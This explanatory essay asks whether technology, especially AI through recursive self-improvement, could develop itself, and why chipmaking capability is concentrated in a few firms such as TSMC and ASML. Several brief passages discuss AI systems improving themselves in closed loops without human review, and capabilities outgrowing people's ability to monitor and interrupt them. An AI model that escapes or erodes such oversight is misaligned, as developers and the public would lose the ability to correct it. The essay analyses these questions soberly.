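# Could technology develop itself without human developers, and what if only a few people can develop it?

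## What would it mean for technology to develop itself?

Developing a technology means choosing a goal for it, then designing, building, testing, manufacturing and maintaining it. People have always done this work, and they have long used machines made by earlier developers to do it. Could machines take over all of it, so that a technology kept improving without human developers? And, with or without such machines, could the number of people able to do this work shrink to a few specialists on whom everyone else depends?

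Whether technology could develop itself has become a practical question because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Researchers call this automated AI research. Its extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which one AI system designs and creates a better one, which creates a better one, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about such machines in 1965. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) writes that the idea stayed abstract and futuristic until recently, and argues that nobody yet has clear frameworks for thinking about how it would turn out.

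### Who does the work today

People at the phone company choose the goals for a new phone's main processor. Product managers and engineers debate whether buyers want longer battery life or a better camera, and decide how much power the chip may draw and what it may cost. Architects then divide the chip into blocks and decide what each block must do. Engineers describe the blocks' behaviour in a specialised programming language, and software does much of the remaining work. It converts the description into logic gates and finds positions for billions of transistors and the wires between them, which no team could do by hand. The engineers set the targets, read the software's reports and step in when it misses a target.

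To build the first samples, the company sends its layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. Testing begins in simulation before then and continues on the samples when they come back. Computers run huge numbers of tests, while engineers decide what to test for and whether a fault is serious enough to reopen the design. Manufacturing at scale still depends on process engineers, who work out why too many chips in a batch fail, though it looks like the most automated step because robots carry the silicon wafers from machine to machine. Nobody can repair a chip, so maintenance means updating software to work around faults found later, and keeping the factory and the design tools in order.

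Machines are therefore already used in every step. They do the most when there is a lot of work and the goal is precisely defined. People still decide what is worth making and explain failures that nobody foresaw. The balance would be different for a new drug, because much of the testing is done on human volunteers and takes years, however fast the chemistry becomes.

### How developers make an AI model

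An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers choose an architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers combine to turn an input into an output, and a learning algorithm, which is the rule for adjusting the numbers. They then gather data, and computers use it to adjust the numbers automatically.

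The first and largest stage is pre-training. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing, and after each attempt the algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, using smaller and more selective data: examples of good answers, people's ratings of the model's replies, and problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as programs that must pass a test. Both stages use compute, the developers' word for the computing power that trains and runs models. The largest runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They are too expensive to use for first trials, so researchers test their ideas on small models beforehand, which also takes compute.

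Developers then test the model on benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with known answers) and check for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, meaning that the model does not pursue what its developers and users intend. Automating all this would take many abilities. Recursive self-improvement "is not a single skill", as the testing company Vals AI writes in its *Vals RSI Index*, because it involves architecture, algorithms, and finding and selecting data across both stages of training.

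A trained model does little until somebody puts software around it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, calls this software the harness. It consists of instructions, tools, stored memory, and rules for when to stop. An agent is a model that works inside a harness, observing results and choosing its next action until the task is done. An agent can often edit its own harness without changing its parameters, which is why so many systems labeled "self-improving" are easy to build and have modest effects.

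Developing an AI model involves the same steps as developing a chip, except that there is almost no manufacturing, because copying a file is nearly free. But running the copies takes chips, buildings and electricity, so the model depends on other technologies whose development is much harder to hand over to software.

### Three claims that people run together

Talk of technology that develops itself usually mixes three claims:

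1. *Assistance*: machines help with development.
2. *Compounding*: improvements in machines make that help stronger, so that each generation makes further progress easier.
3. *Autonomy*: machines can run the whole process without people.

The phone chip is enough to establish assistance but not compounding. Chip designers run their software on computers built with earlier chips, so better chips gave them better tools. But the next chip may also have been harder to design, and the tools only compound if they improve faster than the design problems get harder.

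*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets two conditions for saying that technology develops itself. First, the earlier system must have contributed to its successor, in the sense that changing part of it changes how the successor comes about. Second, the successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a greater improvement with the same resources. Suppose that model A helps its developers make model B, which scores five points higher on some test, in 100 days. B then helps make model C. If gaining another five points takes 80 days, progress is compounding. If it takes 150 days, progress is slowing, even though B is the better model and A helped make it. B might even be able to repeat A's work in a week, because matching a level already reached can get easier while going beyond it does not. Whether two improvements are comparable can be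 hard to judge, because five points near the top of a test may represent far more progress than five in the middle.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on robots, draws the same distinction. A robot can get better at grasping objects through a training procedure, φ, that stays the same from one round to the next (φ<sub>t+1</sub> = φ<sub>t</sub>). Recursive self-improvement, as the review defines it, requires the system to revise φ as well.

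*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) shows how easily the label "self-improvement" can be applied too loosely. In its experiments, Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote programs for a simulated two-armed robot to do tasks like stacking bowls or hanging up a mug, then repaired them after reading reports of their failures. In 14 of the 20 runs, the model made at least one round of repairs. In those runs, the final program's success rate on object arrangements the model had not seen was on average 13.3 percentage points higher than the first draft's. The paper calls this difference "RSI delta", after recursive self-improvement. Yet the runs that began below 80% success finished at 88.9% on average, and those that began higher finished at 92.1%. Repair raised weak first drafts towards a ceiling that depended mostly on the task. The robot's programs improved, but the model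 that wrote them did not change. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can assist development, but not that its improvements compound.

To show that technology can develop itself, we need evidence that it can work without people, as well as evidence that it can make improvements. ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, creates variants of AI models, runs experiments on them and uses the results to choose what to try next. By redesigning one component, it raised a score on a standard benchmark by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human design. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* described this as "nearly three times faster at improving itself", but the figures measure the size of one gain, not how quickly it was made or whether the next would come more easily. The researchers also did not claim that the system works without people. One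 of them, Xu Weixian, said that humans always propose the purpose of the experiments and the core ideas.

Progress could also compound without autonomy if AI assistants made every generation of research faster while people still chose each project. Conversely, an unattended system could make smaller and smaller gains with each cycle until it stalled.

In a case like ASI-Evolve, people still supply research judgement, the ability to decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Chen and colleagues divide this into two difficulties. One is checking whether a result is good, which gets easier wherever a proof checker or a test can do it. The other is choosing what is worth checking, which comes earlier and remains difficult even with better checking tools.

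### A scale of autonomy

In September 2026, Duan, Liu, Tang and colleagues proposed five levels for ordering the many possible arrangements between full human control and full autonomy. Their preprint, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, came from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. It had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it at the end of October in *Could AI ever build itself?* CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* outlines the levels.

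At level one, the AI system carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. For example, an engineer might write a program that has a model answer thousands of questions and then trains it on the correct answers. At level two, the system chooses how to upgrade itself. If it scored poorly in arithmetic, it might decide between more practice problems and a calculator. Over levels three and four, it begins to determine what new information or experience it needs and to adapt to changes after its release to users. At level five, it persistently refines the methods by which AI improves. At every level, an improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and successor systems inherit it, so a chatbot correcting one of its own answers does not count.

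Duan and colleagues gave no date for reaching the top. They expected progress to vary considerably between fields, with a fairly clear path in software engineering and greater obstacles in robotics and scientific discovery.

The scale is useful for ranking systems by how much of the improvement process they steer, but it doesn't measure how much they improve. The robotics review likewise separates autonomy from strength of evidence. A level-five system could revise its own methods every day without making them better. The outline of level five also leaves open who chose the overall goal. The report on the mathematics and search model *ZGCM-1* (2026) uses a different five-level scale that reserves its top level for AI that identifies the research objectives itself, so "level five" can mean different things in different papers. The report also rates each task separately, with running experiments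 at level four but designing the architecture at level two. A single rating for a whole company or field would hide that variation.

Chen and colleagues ask the complementary question of who checks an improvement before it takes effect. A person may review each change ("human in the loop"). Automatic tests may determine whether a change passes, while people audit the outcomes and decide on release ("human on the loop"). Or the system may generate, validate and apply its changes with no human review ("closed loop"). Nearly all the papers in their survey use the second arrangement and improve a system against a fixed, external standard. But the leading AI companies publish only some of what they do, so the survey misses work at the companies where the question matters most.

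A self-improvement loop is only as good as the test it uses to judge changes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a program can pass a finite set of tests and still be wrong. The survey by Chen and colleagues found the strongest self-improvement where formal checkers judge the results and the weakest where a model assesses itself. A system that could also rewrite its own definition of "better" would fully close the loop, but almost no published work goes that far.

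### Three ways to count "a few people"

The second opening question is similarly ambiguous. "A few people can develop it" may refer to those who contribute, those who understand the whole technology, or those who make the decisions.

A technology's contributors are all the people whose work it needs. The phone chip has many thousands of them in several countries, including those who wrote the design software and those who built the foundry's machines. It isn't always clear who counts as a contributor. For example, millions of people wrote the web pages on which AI models train, and most of them had no idea they were contributing to AI.

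Far fewer people understand the whole well enough to explain how the parts fit together and trace a fault that starts in one part and shows up in another. For a modern chip, this may take a team. AI models add another difficulty, because developers can know every step of building a model and still be unable to work out from its billions of parameters why it gave a particular answer.

Deciders choose the goal and who gets the result, and they can start or stop the work. They may be one company's board, but they may also include regulators and legislators, most of whom neither contribute to the technology nor understand it in detail.

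These numbers can move in opposite directions. Thousands of programmers contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, but Linus Torvalds has the final say on what enters the main version. When a company publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, more people can modify that model, but the company still decides what to train next. If agents took over most of the programming at an AI company, it would have fewer contributors but a board of the same size. The same agents might let people with no training write their own software, which would add contributors elsewhere. A new licensing law would add deciders without adding anyone who understands the technology. Concentration of capability, in which few people or organisations can develop an important technology or decide how it is developed, concerns contributors and deciders.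 The number of people who understand a technology can fall without such concentration, even in an industry with many firms and plenty of staff.

Both questions raise worries about control and dependence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the worry about control: what AI systems can do may grow faster than the capacity of developers and governments to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The worry about dependence is that a society may hand over so much work to machines or a few specialists that it can no longer make, repair or replace the things it needs.

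## Does technology already follow its own course, whatever people choose?

Writers described technology as out of control long before machines could do much development work. In this older form of the idea, people still design and build everything, but nobody decides the overall direction. The idea often appears alongside technological determinism, the view that a society's technology determines how its members live and organise themselves. Determinism could be true even if technology were not out of control, because a country might choose a technology freely and then have no choice about its effects.

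### Machines that evolve through human hands

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old graduate from England who had moved there to farm sheep and had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived.

Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler ancestors. He argued that people copy the machines that serve them well and drop the rest, much as natural selection favors animal variants that leave more offspring. This process does not require machines to have a will of their own. People make each improvement for ordinary reasons, but together the improvements make machines steadily more capable and lead more people to spend their lives tending them, which nobody planned. Butler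 expected people to become the machines' domestic animals, and to be treated well because machines would need them for feeding, repairs and reproduction. He thought machines might one day even reproduce themselves, because people would want machines that could make machines.

Butler's letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. He argues that anyone who says this is impossible is admitting that human servitude to machines has already begun.

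Butler developed the argument in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a traveller in a country that has given up most of its machines. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of Victorian ideas about self-reproducing machines, points out that *Erewhon* drops the assumption that one machine must copy itself whole. The novel compares a complicated machine to a city, with different machines making its different parts. Plants that need bees for pollination still reproduce, so a technology that needs people might count as reproducing too. Butler also thought the pressure to develop machines came from the economy, where people profit by making them "breed better and better". The Erewhonians escape by scrapping everything invented in the previous 271 years.

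It is not clear how much of this Butler believed. Some reviewers thought that he was mocking Darwin. He denied it in the *Preface to Second Edition* of the novel, and described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name. In a letter to Darwin that year, he explained that he had first developed the idea for fun and that his target was Bishop Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity. But he kept returning to the subject. In 1865 he published another piece in the same newspaper, which presented machines as extra limbs that people had added to their bodies, and so as part of the human species rather than its rivals.

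So Butler probably did not expect steam engines to rule the world. But the mechanism he described doesn't depend on the joke or on machines being alive. It only requires people to keep choosing the more useful machine, one at a time. The weak point is that people could presumably choose differently.

### Why Ellul thought the choice was not real

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul denied that people could choose technology's course. *The Technological Society* (1954) is about "technique", which he defined as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. This includes bookkeeping and propaganda as well as machines. His argument has roughly five steps.

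1. Once people can measure how well different methods work, the best one selects itself. If one operation kills half as many patients as another, a surgeon who compares them isn't choosing in any interesting sense. He is recording a result.
2. People who keep an inferior method lose out to people who adopt the better one. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, whom the political theorist Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, quotes, made a similar point about countries: once some had grown powerful through science, others had to take it up whatever their traditions.
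3. Each technique creates problems that only another technique can solve. The flying shuttle let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. The spinning jenny then produced more yarn than weavers could use, which called for the power loom.
4. A new technique can combine with any of those that already exist, so the number of possible next steps grows with each addition. Progress therefore speeds up, and because every technique now supports others, nobody can easily go back.
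5. Moral and political objections come from outside this process and have little effect on it. Politicians who want results depend on the same experts and the same calculations.

The third step has good historical support. Winner quotes the economic historian David Landes on how textile machinery increased the demand for coal and steam engines. Steam engines needed iron, and making iron needed more coal. The need to move all these goods then helped bring about the railway and the steamship.

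The first step is much weaker. Efficiency is output per unit of something, and somebody has to decide what to count. A loom that saves labour may waste fuel or injure more workers. Ellul could answer that competition decides, because a mill that counts injuries goes bankrupt if its rivals don't. This seems right where rivals compete on a single measure, as armies often do. It is less convincing for a city choosing between roads and trams, which may have no rival and no agreed measure, or for mills once a law forces all of them to count injuries.

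Ellul did not think the outcome was inevitable in every sense. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, calls it unjust to treat him as a prophet of doom and finds a message of freedom in his work overall. Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, separate his claim that technology is autonomous from his claim that it determines social life, and both from his later thesis of a "technological bluff". In his foreword to the American edition, Ellul wrote that people could change the course of events if enough of them saw the danger and acted on it, but he did not see many such people.

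### What "out of control" can mean

Winner thought the idea of autonomous technology was plainly bizarre if taken literally, but he wanted to know why so many intelligent people kept arriving at it. He concluded that they had noticed different things and were calling them all by the same name.

Some people who say technology follows its own course are complaining about a loss of knowledge. People expect to understand what people have made, but each specialist understands only a small piece, and almost nobody can repair the devices they use. Others mean that the people in charge of a large system do not control it. A third complaint is that technology favours some purposes over others, and that the people running a system may end up serving its requirements.

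Winner added a further sense, technological drift, in which people control each decision but not the combined result. The Skolts, a reindeer-herding people of northern Finland, replaced dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles to make the annual roundup faster, but nobody chose the effects that followed. Without the long winter herding, tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because mechanised roundups exhausted pregnant females. Families who could not afford to buy and run the machines sold their animals, and a highly egalitarian community soon had rich and poor.

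Drift is a particular problem for democratic politics because interest groups form around harms that people can see. By the time the losers know they have lost, they can ask for compensation but not for a different decision. Winner also doubted that such consequences are accidents, because many were foreseeable and societies committed to progress release new inventions expecting them to do more than their makers intended.

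Winner used another term, the technological imperative, for cases where a choice brings obligations with it. A country that decides to use cars must also have roads, fuel, factories and repair shops. Each may be reasonable to build, given the cars, but few people who wanted a car meant to choose all of them. Finally, a society may change its goals to suit its tools. Winner called this "reverse adaptation", and Mars Hill Audio, introducing an excerpt from the book, connects it with the sociologist Robert Merton's remark that technology turns ends into means. For example, a school may begin testing pupils to see how well it teaches reading and end up teaching whatever the tests can score.

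The most serious objection to all this is that it excuses the people responsible. Winner quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry, who wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men". Talk of runaway weapons draws attention away from the officials who order them. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, presented unchecked technology as a partial excuse for Nazi crimes. Winner accepted the danger but still thought that looking for the guilty decision-maker misses something. In a passage that The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* discusses, he proposed asking "What governs?" in place of "Who governs?", to find out whether some constraints would bind whoever held office. Both questions seem worth asking, because drift explains the Skolts' losses better than blaming someone does, but it would poorly explain a weapons programme that particular people proposed,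 funded and defended.

### Groups that argue over a design

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker thought that hindsight had misled determinists. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they went back to a period when nobody knew what a bicycle would look like. Early bicycles had pedals fixed to the front wheel, so a bigger wheel meant more speed, and by the 1870s riders sat dangerously high above the road. Athletic young men liked the machine because it was fast and showed off their nerve. Many women and older men thought it would throw them on their heads. Pinch and Bijker argued that these groups were effectively looking at two different objects, one that worked and one that didn't.

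The air-filled tyre shows how such disagreements end. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists did not mind vibration and found the tyre ugly. They adopted it when riders who used it started winning races, because it then solved a problem they cared about. Over about two decades, the low bicycle with equal wheels and a chain became the only design that most people recognised as a bicycle, and it then looked like the obvious end of a natural progression.

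This is a strong reply to Ellul's first step, because what counted as the better machine depended on who was judging, but it is a weaker reply to drift. Winner (1993), in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, complained that this kind of research explains where designs come from and neglects what they do to people afterwards. Such research also follows the groups that took part in the argument, so it can miss people who had no say, such as the Skolt families who lost their herds and had no part in designing the snowmobile.

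The philosopher Andrew Feenberg accepted that choices shape designs and asked whose choices they had been. In *Questioning Technology* (1999) he discussed the boilers of American steamboats, which exploded for decades and killed or injured thousands of people. Owners opposed safety rules as expensive interference. After Congress imposed them in 1852, engineers built safer boilers, and before long everyone saw thicker walls and safety valves as part of a good boiler rather than a sacrifice of efficiency. Feenberg concluded that technical standards that engineers treat as neutral contain the results of earlier political fights, so the public can reopen them. His examples show that this can happen. They are weaker evidence of how often it does, or of what happens when the harm is slower and harder to see than an explosion.

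### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes thought both sides were right at different times. *Networks of Power* (1983) compares how electricity supply grew in several places, including Chicago, Berlin and London. In each place, the economics favoured expansion. A station that supplied only lighting had to be big enough for evening demand but stood nearly idle during the day, so its managers sought daytime customers such as factories and tramways. More customers justified larger and cheaper generators, which needed still more customers, a pattern that fits Ellul's view.

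The systems nevertheless differed. In Chicago, Samuel Insull built a private monopoly with very large stations. In Berlin, one company expanded under an agreement with the city. London's local authorities protected their own small undertakings, and before the First World War the city had dozens of utilities running on ten frequencies. Engineers there understood the advantages of large stations, but local government mattered more.

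Hughes said that these systems acquired "technological momentum". Power stations and cables last for decades. Engineers who have trained for the work, investors who expect a return and regulators who have written rules to fit the system all have reasons to keep it going in the same direction. A society can therefore shape a young system fairly easily, but as the system ages, it shapes the society more. One of Hughes's examples is the dam that the American government began at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to power the production of nitrates for explosives. The First World War ended before the dam was complete, and politicians and engineers argued for years over what to do with it before it became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity and development agency, in 1933.

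Momentum fits the evidence better than either extreme, though partly because it is a weaker claim. Hughes gave no way to measure it, so it is easy to say afterwards that a system had too much momentum to stop, but hard to predict this beforehand. The most useful kind of test is a case where a society did stop an old, expensive and well-defended system.

### Germany's nuclear power stations

In 2000, reactors produced about 30% of Germany's electricity. A movement against them had been growing since the 1970s, when protesters occupied the site of a planned station at Wyhl and the authorities eventually abandoned the plan. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that banned new stations and limited the remaining output of existing ones. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Months later, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, it reversed that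 decision, closed eight of the seventeen reactors and set closing dates for the rest. The last three shut down in April 2023.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Ellul. Closing working stations early was inefficient by most ordinary measures, but a political movement changed which costs and benefits the country considered. Hughes's idea of momentum fits the case better, since it is visible in the delays, the reversal of 2010 and the roughly €2.4 billion in compensation that the state agreed to pay the operators.

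But Germans never chose to use much less electricity. They replaced nuclear power with other sources, including coal for longer than many of them wanted, so Winner's imperative stayed in place. Nuclear technology also continued to develop elsewhere, as France kept its reactors and China went on building new ones. Reactors were also unusually easy to control, because they are enormous, Germany had only seventeen, and none could run without a state licence. Germany had other ways to make electricity, and no foreign rival could gain a decisive advantage from its giving up nuclear power, whereas companies racing to release AI models constantly feel pressure from competitors. The German case shows that a democracy can give up a mature technology over the objections of its owners, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could stop a technology that is cheap, easy to copy and useful against competitors.

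### From "nobody steers" to "no human develops"

Every technology in these disputes had human developers, even those whose direction nobody chose. So evidence that nobody chooses technology's direction is not evidence that machines could develop it without people. People could also choose the direction without doing the development themselves. For example, the owner of a fully automated shoe company might have machines design, make and test exactly the shoes he asked for. A fully automated laboratory could likewise remain under human control.

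There is still a reason, essentially Butler's, to think that drift would make the loss of human developers more likely. It could happen without anyone wanting it. A firm automates testing because testing is slow, then automates some of the design work because testing now outpaces design. If machines produce designs faster than people can check them, the firm needs machines to check them too. Reverse adaptation could carry this further. Research judgement is hard to automate, but a company might come to need less of it by favouring projects whose results a computer can score. The human part of the work would then shrink even though machines had not learned to do it.

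However, drift gives firms a motive to replace human developers, but it doesn't make machines able to do their work. The industrial revolution was about as unsteered as any change in history, yet it created work for far more engineers than it displaced, because machines could not do what engineers did. Firms will hand over the last human tasks only if machines can do them well and cheaply enough, and drift doesn't determine whether they can. A company could also automate its own developers deliberately, without any drift.

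Drift probably matters more for whether anyone would stop the process partway. German voters could name the thing they opposed and point to the buildings. In a gradual transfer, firms would hand development work to machines one task at a time, and most steps would look like ordinary purchases of better tools. It isn't obvious which of these steps a legislature would vote on.

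## Why does the ability to develop advanced technology end up with few people?

Some advanced technologies depend on only a few organisations, even though no government limited their number. Three companies make nearly all of the world's most advanced processors: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. All three buy an essential machine from one Dutch firm, ASML.

The ability to develop advanced technology ends up with few people, though nobody planned it, because of how inventors learn, unwritten know-how, the cost of factories and the way suppliers depend on each other. It helps to consider these causes separately because automation could weaken some and leave others unchanged.

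### More to learn before anyone can contribute

The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008) that as knowledge accumulates, people must learn more before they can add to it. An education can't be handed over in a day, as a factory can, because every newcomer starts with almost no knowledge and absorbs it at a limited rate. When there is more to learn, newcomers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or they can learn a narrower part of the subject and rely on colleagues for the rest.

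Jones puts this into a formula for the cost of an inventor's education:

E = (b × D)<sup>ε</sup>

D is the depth of knowledge in a field, meaning how much there is to know, and b is the breadth of the part that the inventor learns. The positive number ε sets how quickly the cost rises with the amount learned. If D doubles and inventors don't spend more on their education, b must halve, and it takes two inventors to cover what one used to cover. In the full model, inventors also study somewhat longer, because a growing population makes each invention more valuable.

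To see whether inventors behave like this, Jones used about 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technical fields. Inventors' average age at first patent also rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next, which Jones interprets as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade.

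The number of inventors per patent also differs by field, averaging 2.91 for drugs and 1.41 for amusement devices. But the average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 fields. Jones's explanation is that people would avoid a field that demanded far more schooling for the same income, so inventors in fields with more to learn specialise more instead of studying longer.

The figures on team size are the strongest evidence. The age figures are weaker because they come from a public-records website that gave a unique match for only 56,281 of 224,152 inventors, and Jones warns that these were not a random sample. Teams might also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper travel or a greater willingness to name people on patents. Jones partly addresses this by counting the earlier patents that each patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on, as a measure of the knowledge it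 builds on. Patents with higher counts had larger teams, a pattern that cheaper travel wouldn't obviously produce.

If Jones is right, the number of contributors to a technology rises over time while the number who understand all of it falls.

### What each doubling of chip density costs

The number of transistors on a processor has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity known as Moore's Law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much research this took (their Jones is Charles Jones, another economist). They define research productivity as

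research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year, but the effective number of researchers grew more than 18-fold, so research productivity fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level. The 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* puts the decline at 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, which means the research effort needed for each doubling of the transistor count doubled roughly every ten years.

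Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of "effective researchers" by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the average income of college-educated men. This gives the number of people the money could have hired, not a headcount, since some of it bought machines and materials. The narrowest industry-wide measure of spending gives an 8-fold increase and the broadest gives a 26-fold increase. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold increase, but Intel was a start-up in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so that number mostly reflects the growth of one firm. Every measure shows an increase, and the blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study that applied the method outside the United States and found that ideas were getting harder to find there too.

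Why progress got harder is less clear. The reason may be the burden of knowledge, or it may be that engineers made the easy improvements first, in which case progress would slow even for a researcher who knew everything. The data on chips can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for automation because machines that hold the knowledge of many specialists would help a great deal if the burden of knowledge is the main problem, but less if the remaining improvements are simply difficult.

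### Know-how that nobody has written down

At the end of the 1960s the Intel engineer Ted Hoff had the idea for a processor on a single chip and worked out its architecture with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working design. Jones quotes the writer Michael Malone's claim that "probably only one person in the world" did. That person was Federico Faggin, who had developed a new way of making transistors at Fairchild before Intel hired him.

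Some of what Faggin knew was tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous in the 1960s, using everyday examples like recognising a face. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Published articles described the laser, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working one from written sources alone. Every successful laboratory had been in touch with people who had already built one. The people writing the articles often didn't know which details mattered, so they unintentionally left some out, and a laser could fail because one wire was too long.

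Chip factories have the same problem on a much larger scale. Once Intel had a manufacturing process working in one factory, its "Copy Exactly" policy was to reproduce the equipment and settings in the others. It copied even details with no known effect, because engineers couldn't be sure which ones were safe to change. In 2023 TSMC postponed the opening of its first factory in Arizona, blamed a shortage of skilled workers and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Its American critics suspected that it also wanted cheaper labour, so the episode doesn't clearly show that local workers lacked the skills.

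Something similar may hold in AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, which researches the AI industry, mentions that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to them. Scarce know-how would explain this, but a company might also pay that much for talent or to weaken a rival.

Tacit knowledge limits how many people can do a particular step, because each expert can train only a few others at a time. It also makes abilities easy to lose when a group breaks up. But it doesn't tie an ability to one company for long, as Faggin's move shows. Engineers also turn know-how into software and instruments once they find out what matters. The evidence is mostly case studies, and nobody has a measure of tacit knowledge comparable to a count of names on patents. Tacit knowledge is probably a better explanation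 for why newcomers take years to catch up than for why they never do.

### Costs that only a large seller can recover

A fixed cost is one that a producer must pay however much it sells. Suppose that all the makers of a product together earn a profit of P a year before fixed costs, and that staying at the leading edge costs each of them F a year. Then at most P ÷ F companies can break even, which is six if P is $60 billion and F is $10 billion, but two if F rises to $30 billion.

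A growing market often doesn't make room for more companies, even though P grows. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Where companies can win customers by spending more on a better product, they spend more as the market grows, so F grows too. Chips fit this pattern well. Demand has grown enormously since the early 2000s, yet the number of companies making the most advanced processors has fallen from more than twenty to three.

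TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, spent $13.84 billion on factories and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, and $40.64 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That was about 30% of its revenue. Its newest process, which it calls 2-nanometre, brought in only 8% of the revenue from wafers (the silicon discs it makes chips on) and lowered its profit margin while TSMC was expanding production.

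Samsung's foundry business, TSMC's nearest competitor, had sales of $3.26 billion in the second quarter, while TSMC was spending about four times that much on plant each quarter. Samsung can stay in the business because it also sells memory chips and phones. A new company would need some other source of money, which is why Rapidus, the Japanese company trying to enter the business, depends heavily on money from the Japanese state.

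The market research firm TrendForce estimates each foundry's share of sales. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports TSMC's latest share, and The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives its competitors' shares. Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) gives the annual figures.

| Foundry | 2024 | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
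|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | 64.4% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 9.4% | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| SMIC (China) | 5.7% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| UMC (Taiwan) | 5.2% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| GlobalFoundries (US) | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.2% |

These revenue shares are an imperfect guide to who can make which chips. They include older kinds of chip, which many companies supply, and leave out the processors that Intel makes for itself. A company with a small share may also be able to make advanced chips. Samsung, for example, was already shipping 2-nanometre products at the end of 2025. Of the three ways to count "a few people", the shares mostly help to count deciders. TSMC employs tens of thousands of people, but its managers choose whose chips to make first when its factories are full, as its most advanced ones were in the spring of 2026.

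### One machine, one maker, one supplier of mirrors

Chipmakers draw a circuit by shining light through or off a patterned plate onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. In this step, called lithography, light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. Ordinary advanced machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres.

This kind of light is very hard to produce and handle. Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning them into a hot gas that gives off the light. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors must be smooth almost to the width of an atom.

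ASML is the only company that makes EUV lithography machines. *ASML's Q4 Bookings Double Estimates, Cementing EUV Monopoly with €320–€400M Machines*, a note for investors, puts the price of the top models at €320–400 million each and ASML's share of all lithography at about 90%. ASML gets all its lenses and mirrors from one company, Carl Zeiss SMT, according to an essay on longform.social about ASML's annual report.

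ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines because development took decades and cost too much for several companies to do it for only a handful of possible customers. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, both worked on EUV and gave up. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which compete with one another, all bought shares in ASML and helped pay for its research, since each needed the machine and funding one developer made more sense than each building its own. By the time the machine worked, people at ASML and its suppliers had much of the know-how. A competitor would now have to repeat most of the development work to enter a market that already has a supplier.

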